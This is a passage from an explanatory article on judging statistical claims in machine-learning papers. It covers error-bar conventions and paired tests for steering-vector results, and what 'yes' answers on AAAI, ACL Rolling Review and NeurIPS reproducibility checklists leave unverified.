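| Standard deviation | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.08 |
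| Standard error | 8.9 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| Half-width of a 95% t interval | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.04 |

A reader can use the number of tasks to help choose between these meanings. With 50 independent tasks and a score near 60 percent, token sampling can produce a standard deviation of at most 6.9 points. The standard-error reading implies 8.9 points, which would require another source of variation, such as a new steering vector for each run.

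Even with a clear label, this calculation can't be conclusive, because the paper doesn't say whether the runs were matched. If each steered run shared an environment or task order with one baseline run, and matched scores had a correlation of 0.7, a paired test would lower the standard error to 1.4 points and the p-value to 0.02. With no correlation, the same test would give a p-value of 0.12. Run-to-run standard deviations also can't support or refute a claim about other tasks. A fair conclusion is that the published figures don't establish the gain, but the authors may have data that do.

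A claim about several models is easier to check, because a table with one baseline and one steered score per model lets the reader calculate the paired differences. The reader can then run the t-test and sign-flip test on those differences without any standard deviations. The reader should also compare the number of models in the abstract with the number in the methods section.

### What a "yes" on a checklist leaves open

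Many conferences require authors to complete a reporting checklist. AAAI's *Reproducibility Checklist* covers whether the paper states the number of runs, reports measures of variation as well as averages, and uses appropriate statistical tests. ACL Rolling Review, the shared review system for conferences on language processing, asks authors to say whether a result is a single run, an average or a maximum, and to report the results of their search over settings even if they stopped it early.

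The checklist for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, is more specific about error bars. Under its guidelines, authors should state what varied, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. Authors may also answer "No" if they explain why. In a copy of the instructions headed *paper information checklist*, one example of a valid reason for omitting error bars is that they would take too much computation.

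Whoever wrote the careless abstract could truthfully answer "yes" to all three AAAI questions by reporting three runs per arm, a standard deviation of 4 points and a paired t-test with a p-value of 0.037, but those answers would not show that the claim about small models lacks support.

A "yes" may also rest on a small part of the paper. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) answers "yes" to the NeurIPS question about error bars and points to one subsection with means and standard deviations "across prompt-pair samples". The guidelines ask for error bars at least on the experiments behind the main claims, and this answer doesn't show that the main comparisons have them. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) also answers "yes" and gives a more useful justification, 95 percent bootstrap intervals, but the reader still has to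 find out what was resampled.

Outside readers can now check more of these answers, because ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that completed checklists would appear with accepted papers. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 73,922 answers from that conference. Six percent of the checklists contained logical contradictions, and 44.9 percent of the explanations for a "no" were empty, very brief or otherwise poor. Some sections cited for a "yes" didn't address the question, but Jinnath and Zhao don't estimate how often. They also treat many references to the same few sections as a warning sign, but this is weaker evidence because the instructions explicitly allow such references.

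In their checklists, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review both ask about the computation used by the whole project, including experiments left out of the paper. The answer can reveal a search that the paper barely mentions. If the reported runs need 20 processor-hours and the project used 400, the reader should look for an account of the other 380.
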